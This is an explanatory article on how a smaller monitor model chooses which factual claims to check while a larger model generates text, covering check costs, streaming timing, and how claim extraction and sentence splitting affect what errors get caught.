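# How a Weaker Model Chooses Which Claims to Verify While a Stronger Model Writes

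## What the monitor does and why it cannot check everything

False statements written by a language model look much like true ones. One remedy is to have a second model, the *monitor*, read the text as the first model, the *generator*, writes it. The monitor picks out some of the factual claims, compares them with evidence, and raises an alarm when one fails. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false on its own, such as one about a date, a quantity, or who did what. An *unsupported claim* is either false or not backed by the available evidence.

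The monitor is usually smaller and less capable than the writing model, and it rarely has time to read more than a fraction of the text. Its usefulness therefore depends a great deal on which parts it reads closely.

### Why the checker is usually the weaker model

The plainest reason the monitor cannot check everything is that checking takes computing power. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) points out that a checking model takes processor time from the generator and slows the answer down. A small checker takes less, and claim checkers can be very small. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one with 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which runs in under a gigabyte of graphics memory. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents another with one billion parameters.

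The evidence on whether small models check claims well is mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different sizes on the same 300 real-world claims, with the same evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters reached the right verdict on 186 claims. A 27-billion-parameter model of the same family managed 156, because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. The test measured only how well the models read evidence, since they did not have to search for it, and 186 out of 300 is a modest score. The paper also summarises a study of fifteen models in which verifiers worked from their own knowledge. Verifiers that were better at solving a problem were also better at checking answers to it, and the errors of stronger generators were much harder to detect. A small monitor is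 therefore probably at less of a disadvantage when it is given good evidence than when it has to know the answer itself.

Apart from price, the pairing also interests researchers who study how a supervisor can oversee an AI system more capable than itself. A small model checking a large one can stand in for that situation, which could one day include human experts overseeing systems that outperform them. The analogy is loose, because human supervisors and small language models have different gaps, but researchers can run the experiment now and count the errors.

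In this literature, "weak" can describe a check as well as a model. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call a check weak when it is fast and noisy, and strong when it is resource-intensive and trustworthy, as when a user inspects the output. They study when to accept a weak check's verdict and when to use a strong check. A weaker model typically supplies weak checks, but a strong model can too if it looks only briefly.

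### From newsroom triage to a pipeline

*Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) describes the standard steps of automated fact-checking: find the claims, rank them by importance, gather evidence on those at the top, and give a verdict, which may be that there is not enough information. The first step discards sentences that make no factual assertion, such as the opinion that some team is the best in the tournament. It keeps claims that someone can look up, such as that the United States will co-host the tournament. Some of these claims may not be worth checking, so the second step estimates what researchers call their *check-worthiness*.

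The steps copy what journalists do by hand. A typical article about one claim takes about a day to research and write, so fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes how fact-checkers weigh the harm a misleading claim could do against the effort of checking it, often before they know whether it can be checked at all. The survey also reports interviews with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. Most doubted that tools for automatic verdicts would come into use in the foreseeable future, but they wanted help finding claims and evidence.

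Early fact-checking software therefore focused on choosing which claims to check. A team at the University of Texas at Arlington began building ClaimBuster in December 2014. *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, by Hassan, Li and Tremayne, laid the groundwork for it with a collection of labelled debate sentences. During the 2016 US election campaign, ClaimBuster took closed captions from live television, scored each sentence on how much it deserved checking, and immediately posted the highest-scoring sentences online.

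The debates also show how little professional fact-checkers could cover. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, counted 30,737 sentences in the 21 primary debates of that campaign. CNN published verdicts on 224 claims and the fact-checking site PolitiFact on 118. Most of these sentences needed no check. In older debates, the project's annotators had marked about 24 percent of the candidates' sentences as factual and worth checking. If the primaries had a similar mix, CNN covered roughly 3 percent of the sentences worth checking.

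Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, applies the same pipeline to AI agents, programs that search the web and act on a user's behalf. An agent is easy to mislead if it accepts everything it retrieves, but investigating every claim is slow and expensive, so Schlichtkrull has the agent rank claims first, as newsrooms do. Claims with low stakes can get a cheaper check or none. However, the claims come from documents that are already complete when the agent starts checking them.

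### What a check costs

A machine does not need a day to check a claim, but checking still takes time. VeriScore is an automatic method for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers. For an average answer of 14 sentences, it makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, finds 23 of them, runs 23 web searches and then makes 23 more model calls for the verdicts. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 60 calls and 100 seconds. The paper introduces a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, which made the whole process 6.6 times faster. Measured against VeriScore, the fast method was less accurate, missing 15 percent of the claims and giving a different verdict on a further 18 percent.

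Checking can also cost more money than writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven large models write misleading news articles and a fact-checking agent investigate them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from under 4 for the most expensive generator to 169 for the cheapest. These articles were deliberate misinformation, so the figures may not apply to honest text with a few errors. Web searches accounted for 11.46 of the 17.86 cents, and a smaller monitor saves only on the rest. Even if the checking model were free, the searches alone would cost about eight times as much as the writing.

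All of this concerns finished text. While the generator is still writing, the monitor cannot compare all the claims and check the most important ones. It has to decide whether to check each claim before seeing later ones, and a check used early is not available later. Also, not every sentence in an unfinished text commits the generator to anything. *interwhen* (2026), which deals with models that reason step by step before they answer, notes that such reasoning is full of hypotheses and backtracking, which makes it hard to identify the steps worth verifying.

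In exchange, the monitor gets a chance to stop an error before the generator builds on it. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) reports that, among answers with at least one false sentence, every sentence from the first error onward was false in 26 percent of answers on one set of questions and 49 percent on another. These shares are somewhat inflated because they include answers whose only false sentence is the last one. ClaimBuster also worked live, but nobody interrupted the candidates, whereas a monitor's alarm can change the rest of the text.

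### Forty claims and five checks

Suppose a generator writes a report of 800 tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), or roughly 600 words. The report contains 40 claims, 2 of them unsupported, and the monitor can check only 5, given how fast the generator writes and how long a check takes. The claim counts match an illustration in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a study of partial audits of AI-written texts. One claim per 20 tokens is realistic, since the answers that Rajendhran and colleagues collected average one per 18 or 19. In that collection, 32 to 41 percent of the claims lacked support in the retrieved evidence, although many of the answers came from models that are now old and small. The example's lower rate of 5 percent suits a strong generator, but it makes the monitor's job harder because most of its checks will land on supported claims.

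Two measures describe how the monitor does. *Claim coverage* is the share of all claims in the text that it checks, here 5 out of 40, or 12.5 percent. *Error coverage* is the share of the unsupported claims that it catches. Claim coverage is settled as soon as the monitor has made its 5 checks, while error coverage depends on where the checks fell. If the monitor picks at random and its verdicts are always right, there are three possible results:

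| Unsupported claims among the 5 checked | Claim coverage | Error coverage | Chance with random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0% | 76.3% |
| One | 12.5% | 50% | 22.4% |
| Both | 12.5% | 100% | 1.3% |

In the top row, 35 of the 40 claims go unchecked. The probability that one error is among them is 35/40, and given that, the probability that the other is too is 34/39. The product is 0.763, so the monitor misses both errors in about three reports out of four. If the number of checks stays the same, it misses both more often in longer texts. Bańka and Chudziak find that 5 random checks miss both of 2 errors 22 percent of the time among 10 claims and 88 percent of the time among 80.

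Averaged over many reports, a monitor that picks claims at random has an error coverage of 12.5 percent, the same as its claim coverage. For a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of the two errors, it would have to check 27 of the 40 claims, and for a 90 percent chance of catching both, 38. The budget allows only five checks, so the monitor can improve only by picking wrong claims more often than chance would. A monitor that favors claims that are easy to look up may do worse than random picking if the generator seldom gets those claims wrong.

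The table assumes that the monitor's verdicts are always correct, but real monitors make mistakes. An error counts as caught only if the monitor picks the claim and judges it correctly. A monitor that checked all 40 claims and approved every one would have claim coverage of 100 percent and error coverage of zero.

### What kind of evidence there is

The most useful experiment would record which claims a small monitor picks to check while a larger model writes, then compare them with the claims that turn out to be wrong. Four searches of preprints posted since October 2025 found no such study, but they did not cover forums or company blogs, where one may exist.

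Several studies come close to this setup, but each lacks one part of it. Elimelech and colleagues select claims during generation: their system picks completed equations out of a model's reasoning and tests each in about 25 milliseconds. But the checker is ordinary mathematical software, which cannot detect errors in prose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, run a separate language model alongside the generator, but it inspects every reasoning step, so it does not choose what to check. Most of what follows about choosing therefore comes from neighbouring fields. Fact-checking research has examined how to rank claims in some depth, but mostly claims made by people in finished text. Work on streaming moderation deals with interrupting a model mid-answer, usually over harmful rather than false content. Studies of verifiers measure how well one model judges another's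 work once someone has decided what to judge. Audit theory provides the mathematics of partial checks, which Bańka and Chudziak simplify by assuming that checks are chosen at random and always give the right verdict.

One condition in the experiments of Ko and colleagues comes closest to a weak monitor checking a strong generator. A verifier with 7 billion parameters judged each sentence from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and GPT-4o rewrote the sentences that failed. The verifier read every sentence, so the experiment did not test selection, and the two models ran at the same time only in simulation. The result is still a reason for caution, because the score for factual correctness fell from 34.8 to 29.4 on ambiguous questions answered without reference documents. Ko and colleagues suspect over-correction, the needless rewriting of good sentences. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the generator,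 and the same verifier and rewriter, the score rose from 23.7 to 29.4.

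## Checking text while it is still being written

Ko and colleagues' verifier checked one sentence at a time. A monitor can also act on as little as one token or wait for the whole answer. Waiting for less text lets it stop an error sooner but gives it less evidence of where the text is going.

### Token, entity, sentence or whole answer

*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) uses detectors that compare the generator's likeliest next tokens with a source document and make unsupported ones less probable before the generator commits to one. The simplest detector checks only numbers and rejects any that are not in the source. In three generators, it cut unsupported numbers written as digits by 65 to 86 percent and increased running time by only 5 to 9 percent. However, it also rejects correct totals and percentages that the generator calculated. Beccard trained another detector, with 68 million parameters,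 for factual claims in general, but it performed poorly. Its F1, which rises with errors found and falls with false alarms, was 39 out of 100. It reliably reduced errors in only one of three generators, which took more than eight times as long with the detector running.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) check entities, which are names, dates, places and citations. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries and a detector can judge them as soon as they appear, whereas judging a claim usually requires the complete sentence. Their detector is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations and runs no searches. On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version caught about 70 percent of the fabricated entities while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the genuine ones.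 The detector is less suited to errors in which every entity is real but the relation between them is wrong, such as crediting one real chemist with another's discovery.

A separate monitor often has no access to the generator's activations, but it can read the text and use its own activations instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, and the detectors lost little accuracy. However, all of them did worse on text from larger models, which is the kind of text a weak monitor has to check. The researchers' explanation is that a small model may not know enough to recognise some of the larger model's true statements.

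Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that text should be checked for harmful content one sentence at a time, because single tokens carry too little meaning for steady verdicts and a verdict on the whole answer comes too late. Averaged over five test sets, their 4-billion-parameter guard, SentGuard, caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe ones. The corresponding averages for a guard that judges every token were about 70 and 9 percent. Checking by sentence may not explain the whole difference, because SentGuard was also specially trained on unfinished answers. Without that training, the share of unsafe answers it caught within two sentences fell from 89 to 61 percent on one test set.

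Sentences also suit fact-checking because each one usually completes a thought. But a sentence often contains several claims, so the monitor still has to split it.

### Check at the end, pause, or overlap

Yu and colleagues compare three ways to time the checks relative to the writing. The average answer has 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about 10, and one call to the guard takes 36 milliseconds.

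The guard can read the answer once, after the generator has written all 16 chunks. This adds 36 milliseconds, but until the check finishes, the user either waits or reads unchecked text. Alternatively, the generator can pause after each chunk until the guard has read it. The 16 calls then add a total of 576 milliseconds.

In the overlapping arrangement, the generator writes each chunk into a hidden buffer, and the guard checks it while the generator writes the next. The user sees a chunk once it has passed. Only the last check runs after the generator has finished writing, so the added delay is again 36 milliseconds, although the guard now makes 16 checks.

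The overlap works as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 160 tokens a second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, and the guard keeps up. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls a little further behind with each one and the total delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues estimated all these delays by replaying stored answers, so the delays may differ in a live service with many users.

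*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) expresses the same constraint as the time a guard needs for one decision divided by the time the generator needs for one token. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. If it is higher, the number of extra tokens released is the ratio, rounded up, minus one. The paper's seven guards have 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and need 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The ratio ranges from 0.024, for the smallest guard with a 70-billion-parameter generator, to 0.969, for the largest guard with an 8-billion-parameter generator. A small monitor can therefore easily keep up with a large generator if it only has to read.

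### Five checks in ten seconds

A fact-checking monitor often has to look things up as well. Take again the report of 800 tokens and 40 claims. Suppose the generator writes 80 tokens a second, and a check that includes a web search takes 2 seconds. The report takes 10 seconds to write, so one worker checking one claim at a time can check 5 of the 40 claims, which is the monitor's budget.

The ratio gives the same result. At 80 tokens a second, one token takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a check of 2,000 milliseconds has a ratio of 160. During each check the generator writes another 160 tokens, or 8 claims. In general,

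checks completed = workers × tokens in the text ÷ latency ratio,

which here is 1 × 800 ÷ 160 = 5. The table varies the speed and the number of workers, counts only whole checks, and stops at 40 because there are no more claims.

| Generator speed | Writing time | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 40 s | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 tokens a second | 20 s | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
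| 80 tokens a second | 10 s | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 160 tokens a second | 5 s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 320 tokens a second | 2.5 s | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

These counts are slightly high because a check cannot start until the generator has written the claim. If the monitor picks one of the last 8 claims, which are written in the final 2 seconds, the verdict comes after the report is complete. The assumed 2 seconds per check may also be too short. VeriScore averages about 1.7 seconds per call, and each check takes two calls, one for the search and one for the verdict. At 3.3 seconds per check, the monitor can check only three claims instead of five.

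Eight workers could check everything at 80 tokens a second, and the last verdict would arrive about 2 seconds after the last word. They would also run eight times as many searches, so the limit would become the cost.

A faster verdict has limited benefit because it does not shorten the search for evidence. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) used a 2-billion-parameter verifier that lists the unsupported passages in an answer. An empty list means that it found none, so the first symbol after the list's fixed opening shows whether it found any. By supplying the opening and stopping at that symbol, they cut the processing time for 2,015 answers from 446 to 68 seconds, and F1 stayed at 83.4. Stopping early loses the location of the error, but this would matter little to a monitor that checks one sentence at a time. However, Gong and Chen's verifier read completed answers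 with the evidence already supplied.

A fast detector could instead help choose the five claims. Suppose the rates that Obeso and colleagues report for entities held for the 40 claims. The detector would flag 70 percent of the 2 unsupported claims and 10 percent of the 38 supported ones, or 1.4 + 3.8 = 5.2 claims on average, which is almost exactly the five that can be checked. Searches on the flagged claims would then catch close to 70 percent of the errors, compared with 12.5 percent for random picks, if the searches led to the right verdict. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because many wrong claims contain no fabricated entity.

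### Why safety filters have an easier job

SentGuard and the guards of Kavumba and colleagues judge text by what it contains. They can recognise instructions for making a weapon from the text alone, but a false date looks just like a true one, so checking it requires an outside source. A safety guard can therefore decide in milliseconds while a fact-checker may need seconds, and a delay of 36 milliseconds is a poor guide to how long fact-checking would take.

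Harmful content also tends to appear early in an answer, whereas an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a report. SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after reading only 5 to 27 percent of the text, depending on the test set. In the test set that Kavumba and colleagues used for timing, 91 percent of the answers turned harmful in the first sentence. A system can stop a harmful answer when it detects the harm, which saves all the remaining tokens. If a report is sound apart from one unsupported claim, a reader would still want the rest. The savings that safety researchers report from early stopping therefore do not apply to fact-checking.

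Some factual checks are almost as fast as a safety guard because they don't need to search for evidence. For example, a system that summarises a document can compare each sentence with the document. Beccard's number detector works this way. Such a check shows only that the text agrees with the source, which may be wrong.

### Checking and correcting sentence by sentence

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), an early system, pauses after every sentence. The model writes a sentence, picks out its factual details and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The same model then answers each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from search results. It corrects details that the evidence contradicts and rewrites sentences that the evidence does not cover. If support is still missing after the rewrite, the system attaches a warning.

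The test was to write short biographies, scored by the share of small factual statements that an automatic checker found to be supported. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this share was 71.8 percent without checks, 75.2 percent when the model checked itself from memory, and 94.5 percent when it used search. A method that searched for evidence and edited the biography only after it was complete reached 74.3 percent. The timing of the checks may explain part of that gap, but the two methods also search and edit differently. EVER was also slow, taking between 115 and 196 seconds per biography, depending on the version.

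Ko and colleagues isolate the effect of timing better. Their system, Streaming-VR, runs no searches and corrects each sentence that its verifier rejects. The comparison system used the same verdicts and rewriter but corrected the whole answer at the end. Working sentence by sentence cut the number of rewritten tokens by 40 percent on one set of questions and 32 percent on the other. In a timed comparison, it reduced the average time to correct an answer from 5.98 seconds to 3.07. The answers were about equally accurate either way.

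That result does not rule out an accuracy benefit from catching errors early, because the experiment could not have detected one. Ko and colleagues cut finished answers into sentences and fed these to the verifier in order, so the generator never continued from a corrected sentence. The study does show that the rewriter matters more than the verifier. When the small verifier also did the rewriting, the answers were no more accurate than without any correction.

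In *interwhen*, the generator does continue from the correction. While a model reasons, the system periodically starts a side copy of it to extract from the text so far whatever a program can check, such as moves in a maze. (An earlier version had the model write in a special format instead.) The program checks these against the rules and returns "unknown" if the text does not yet contain enough to decide. The main copy keeps writing throughout. If the program finds a violation, the system discards everything written since the side copy started, inserts an explanation of the mistake, and lets the model resume from there.

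Checking text during writing did better than checking only the final answer, given the same checking programs and number of attempts. Accuracy was 97.9 percent against 88.8 on mazes, 85.3 against 74.8 on questions about maps, and 76.5 against 64.0 on a programming test. This is the best evidence here that stopping an error early improves what comes after it. However, these tasks have explicit rules, so a program can check correctness almost without error. A monitor that relies on a few search results will be wrong more often, and each false alarm makes the generator discard correct text.

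### What the monitor cannot see yet

A check during generation judges a *prefix*, the text up to some point, but what it means for half a sentence to be true is not obvious. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) propose in *PrefixNLI* that a source supports a prefix if some sensible completion would give a text that the source supports. If the source says that a factory opened in 1994, it supports "The factory opened in" but not "The factory opened in 1997", however the sentence goes on.

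Earlier systems had the generator quickly draft an ending and then judged the completed text. They could not tell whether an error was in the text already written or only in the drafted ending, so they sometimes penalised a sound prefix. Kavumba and colleagues deliberately judge a prefix by its likely continuations, training their guard to predict how harmful these are on average. This is reasonable for a request to build a bomb, where the opening words already show the direction, but a prefix like "The factory opened in" gives no indication of whether the year will be right.

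Harary and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter checker on prefixes and compared it with the same model trained only on complete texts. When the checkers had seen less than about a third of a sentence, the prefix-trained one had an F1 of 27.0 and the other 4.9. Both improved as the sentence grew. Training on prefixes helps, but 27.0 is still low, and a monitor that acts so early will often be wrong. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter summarising model guided by the prefix-trained checker matched the faithfulness and speed of an 8-billion-parameter model while using half the memory.

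Waiting for the end of the sentence removes much, but not all, of this difficulty. A report may state that a drug halves the risk of stroke and add, two sentences later, that this held only for patients over 70. A monitor that checks the first statement immediately may flag a claim that the generator was about to qualify. A sentence can also refer to something that the text has not yet identified. If a report opens with "The company lost a third of its customers in a year" and names the company only in the next paragraph, the monitor has no company name to search for until then.

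Contradictions raise a different problem, because they don't exist until the second of two conflicting claims is written. Suppose a draft lists a firm as having 40 employees on page 2 and 55 on page 9. A monitor can notice the conflict at page 9 only if it keeps the earlier text in view, and the page that needs correcting may be page 2, which is already written.

Nobody seems to know how often such cases occur. Beccard points out that the standard dataset of labelled errors in document-based answers marks them in completed text, although a token may become unsupported only because of what comes after it. Beccard knows of no such dataset that labels each prefix. Safety moderation provides some indirect evidence. Yu and colleagues gave partial answers to guards designed for complete ones. On their own test set, which includes the model's reasoning, three such guards flagged between 45 and 59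 percent of the safe answers at some point in the text. A monitor trained on complete texts could well make similar mistakes when checking facts.

### Pausing or rolling back

Despite these drawbacks, stopping an error early is useful because one false sentence often leads to others. But an overlapping check is too slow to prevent these later errors by itself. In the 800-token report, the generator writes 8 more claims before the verdict on the first one arrives.

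The system could pause the generator for each check. Five pauses of 2 seconds would double the writing time from 10 seconds to 20, whether or not the monitor finds anything. Alternatively, the generator could keep writing during each check and roll back only after an alarm, as *interwhen* does. It would then discard the 160 tokens written during the check and spend 2 seconds rewriting them. If the monitor picks five claims at random, an average of 0.25 of them are unsupported, so rewriting adds an average of half a second per report. If the monitor also wrongly flags one in ten of the supported claims it checks, the average rises to about one and a half seconds. Rolling back adds much less time than pausing, unless alarms are very frequent.

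Discarding text works only if nobody has used it yet. This is no problem for a report that people read only after it is finished. In a live chat, the display would have to lag 2 seconds behind the generator, or sentences would vanish while the user was reading them. An AI agent can send a message or change a database, and some of these steps cannot be undone. *interwhen* makes an exception for actions that change data and holds them back until the check is complete.

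The timing can also depend on the claim. A date or quantity is usually final by the end of its sentence, so the monitor can check it immediately, before a mistake can cause errors in the text that follows. Broad statements about causes or effects are more likely to be qualified later. Checking them a paragraph late probably does little harm and avoids some needless interruptions to the generator.

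## Splitting sentences into claims and what is lost

A monitor chooses which claims to check from a list, so it can never choose a claim that is missing from the list. Producing this list is called *extraction*. The extractor is usually a language model that follows written instructions and a few examples. It drops text with nothing to check, such as advice and opinions. It splits sentences that make several claims, which is called *decomposition*, and rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. Any of these operations can lose or change something the generator wrote.

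### From FActScore to Claimify

Much of the work on extraction goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scores the accuracy of long answers. It split biographies into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. The paper used this unit because a single verdict on a whole sentence can hide which parts are supported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score weights all facts equally, so a generator could raise it by adding trivial ones, which matters if the score is also used as a reward in training.

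FActScore extracts every statement in a text. This works for biographies, where nearly all the content can be checked, but in other texts it also extracts opinions and anecdotes. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that it also leaves pronouns in place. For example, one extracted fact was that "his" film credits include *The Game*, which doesn't include a name to search for.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) reuses FActScore's splitting instructions and adds steps that replace vague references with names and discard claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues report that the relevance step also discards checkable claims, and that processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. SAFE also splits text too finely. From a text about Longwood House, it produced four separate claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums,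 and one of the best in the world. A monitor that can check only five claims could use four of its checks on these.

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only checkable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays in one piece. The extractor reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it so it can fill in names. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. They complained that SAFE included personal opinions, overlapping claims, and trivia such as "3.2 is a number".

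Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a method that extracts claims in stages. It first removes uncheckable content, rewriting any sentence that is only partly checkable. It then checks whether readers who knew the question and the surrounding text would agree on what the sentence means, and drops the whole sentence if they would not. Finally, it writes out the claims from the remaining sentences, with brackets around anything inferred from the context.

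### How much of a sentence the claims cover

A simple test of claim extraction is whether a method finds at least one claim in each sentence that contains one. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this too lenient. From the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes," a method could extract "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes." It would pass, although it kept an opinion and lost both numbers.

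Their own measure is *element-level coverage*. A model breaks the sentence into pieces of information, labels each one as verifiable or not, and checks whether the extracted claims include it. The method in the example misses both numbers, which are verifiable, and wrongly includes "iconic", which is not.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran several methods, all with GPT-4o, on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The table includes DnD, which splits sentences and fills in context in a single step. It omits FActScore, which they did not test.

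| Method | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Claims that follow from the text | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% | 22,786 |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 7,420 |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% | 12,406 |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% | 27,717 |

Claimify and SAFE capture almost the same share of the verifiable content, but SAFE uses nearly twice as many claims. Five random picks from SAFE's list would cover about half as much of the text as five from Claimify's. VeriScore's list is short and clean but leaves out 44 percent of the verifiable content. It found no claim in about a third of the sentences that human annotators marked as factual. If errors are equally likely throughout the verifiable content, a monitor using VeriScore's list would miss 44 percent of them even if it checked every listed claim perfectly.

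These figures come from Claimify's developers, who used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to judge coverage. When they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97 percent of the model's coverage labels.

The number of claims in a text thus depends partly on the splitting method. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who was a medallist at the European Championships in 1986, which could count as one claim or as three, about her medal, the venue and the date. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same collection of biographies. The average number of valid claims per biography ranged from 20 to 42, and the FActScore also changed with the method. Checking five claims per biography would give a claim coverage of 25 percent by the lowest count and 12 percent by the highest.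 Coverage figures are comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

### One sentence split four ways

Suppose a report on the Norfield paper mill says, "The mill closed in March 2019, probably because the city had doubled its water charges." The mill did close that month, and the city had doubled its charges, but the mill closed because its largest customer went bankrupt. The table shows what a perfect verifier would find with each way of splitting the sentence.

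| Splitting | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence, with the mill's name filled in | Fails, but a bare verdict does not show which part is wrong |
| Coarse | The Norfield mill closed in March 2019. The Norfield mill probably closed because the city had doubled its water charges. | The claim about the cause fails |
| Fine | The Norfield mill closed. The closure was in March 2019. The city doubled its water charges. | All pass, and the error disappears |
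| Fine, with the cause as its own claim | The three claims above, plus: The higher water charges caused the closure. | The claim about the cause fails, but "probably" is gone |

In the third row, every claim is true but the original sentence is false, since its error is in the word "because", which none of the claims include. The fourth row keeps the cause but loses the hedge. If the evidence showed only that water bills were the most likely of several reasons, the original sentence would be fair but the claim without the hedge would fail, so the monitor would raise a false alarm. An extractor can also mistake "probably" for a sign of opinion and drop the whole sentence, including the date. Coarse splitting works best here because it keeps both the cause and the hedge, and it takes two checks instead of four.

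Splitting can also expose a false causal claim, provided that the cause gets a claim of its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two scientific claims about how a gene variant affects nerve cells. They differ in only one word, with the variant correctly described as "delaying" the degeneration of certain cells in the first and falsely described as "causing" it in the second. Without splitting, the checker approved both. After splitting, it rejected the false part, which two true statements in the same sentence had masked.

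Every claim in the third row follows from the text, so checking for that does not detect the loss. Element-level coverage would detect it only if the model listed the causal link among the sentence's pieces of information. When every claim follows from the text, the monitor can safely reject a sentence if one of its claims is false. To approve a sentence because all its claims are true, the claims together must imply the sentence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees splitting preserves truth.

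### When splitting helps

Evidence on whether splitting improves verdicts is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested it on several datasets, where splitting typically turned a claim into two to four facts, so checking it cost two to four times as much. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4, while for smaller, specialised checkers it rose in some cases and fell in others. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised F1 by 31.6 percent on claims about numbers. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also about numerical claims, found that splitting made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions distracted the model from the central fact.

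Part of the difficulty is that if a sentence passes only when all its parts pass, each added part is another chance for a false alarm. A checker that approves 95 percent of true parts will approve a true four-part sentence only 81 percent of the time (0.95 to the fourth power), if its mistakes are independent. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports this pattern on short claims. With one large model, F1 was 86.2 without splitting and between 81.1 and 85.9 with three splitting methods. The paper's own method was the best of the three, and it scored below not splitting mainly because it rejected supported claims. However, the test supplied the evidence, so splitting could not help by improving the search for it.

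Splitting may help only when each part comes with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on a collection of 399 rumours from Twitter about breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the passages in news articles that settled it. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged whole rumours under three conditions:

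- With the rumour unsplit and all the evidence supplied, F1 was 0.564.
- With the rumour split and the same full evidence repeated after each part, it was 0.587, a small and uncertain gain.
- With the rumour split and each part followed by its own evidence, it was 0.627.

Both split conditions also gave the model the annotators' verdicts on the parts, which no monitor would have. Without these verdicts, matched evidence gave an F1 of 0.549, lower than with no splitting. When the model used its own earlier verdicts on the parts, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, although both figures varied considerably between runs. The model therefore needs fairly reliable verdicts on the parts as well as matched evidence. A monitor can obtain matched evidence by searching separately for each part, but this takes more searches.

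The best size of claim also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) repeatedly merged single facts from biographies in pairs to make claims of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They then measured how confident three small verifiers were at each size, using retrieved passages as evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, and an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about pairs. A T5 model trained specifically for the task was most confident about groups of four, even though it was the smallest of the three, with 3 billion parameters. A developer therefore cannot assume that a weaker monitor needs smaller claims.

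Lu and colleagues trained a small controller to decide when to split claims, rewarding it for raising the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities the verifier gives to "true" and "false". Confidence usually rose and fell with accuracy, but it can be misleading. The controller raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on claims with two or four facts from the search assistant Perplexity. But on four-fact claims from ChatGPT, checked against retrieved passages, it produced the highest confidence of five methods and the lowest accuracy, 65 percent against 81 to 89 for the others. Measuring accuracy on labelled examples is a safer way to choose the claim size.

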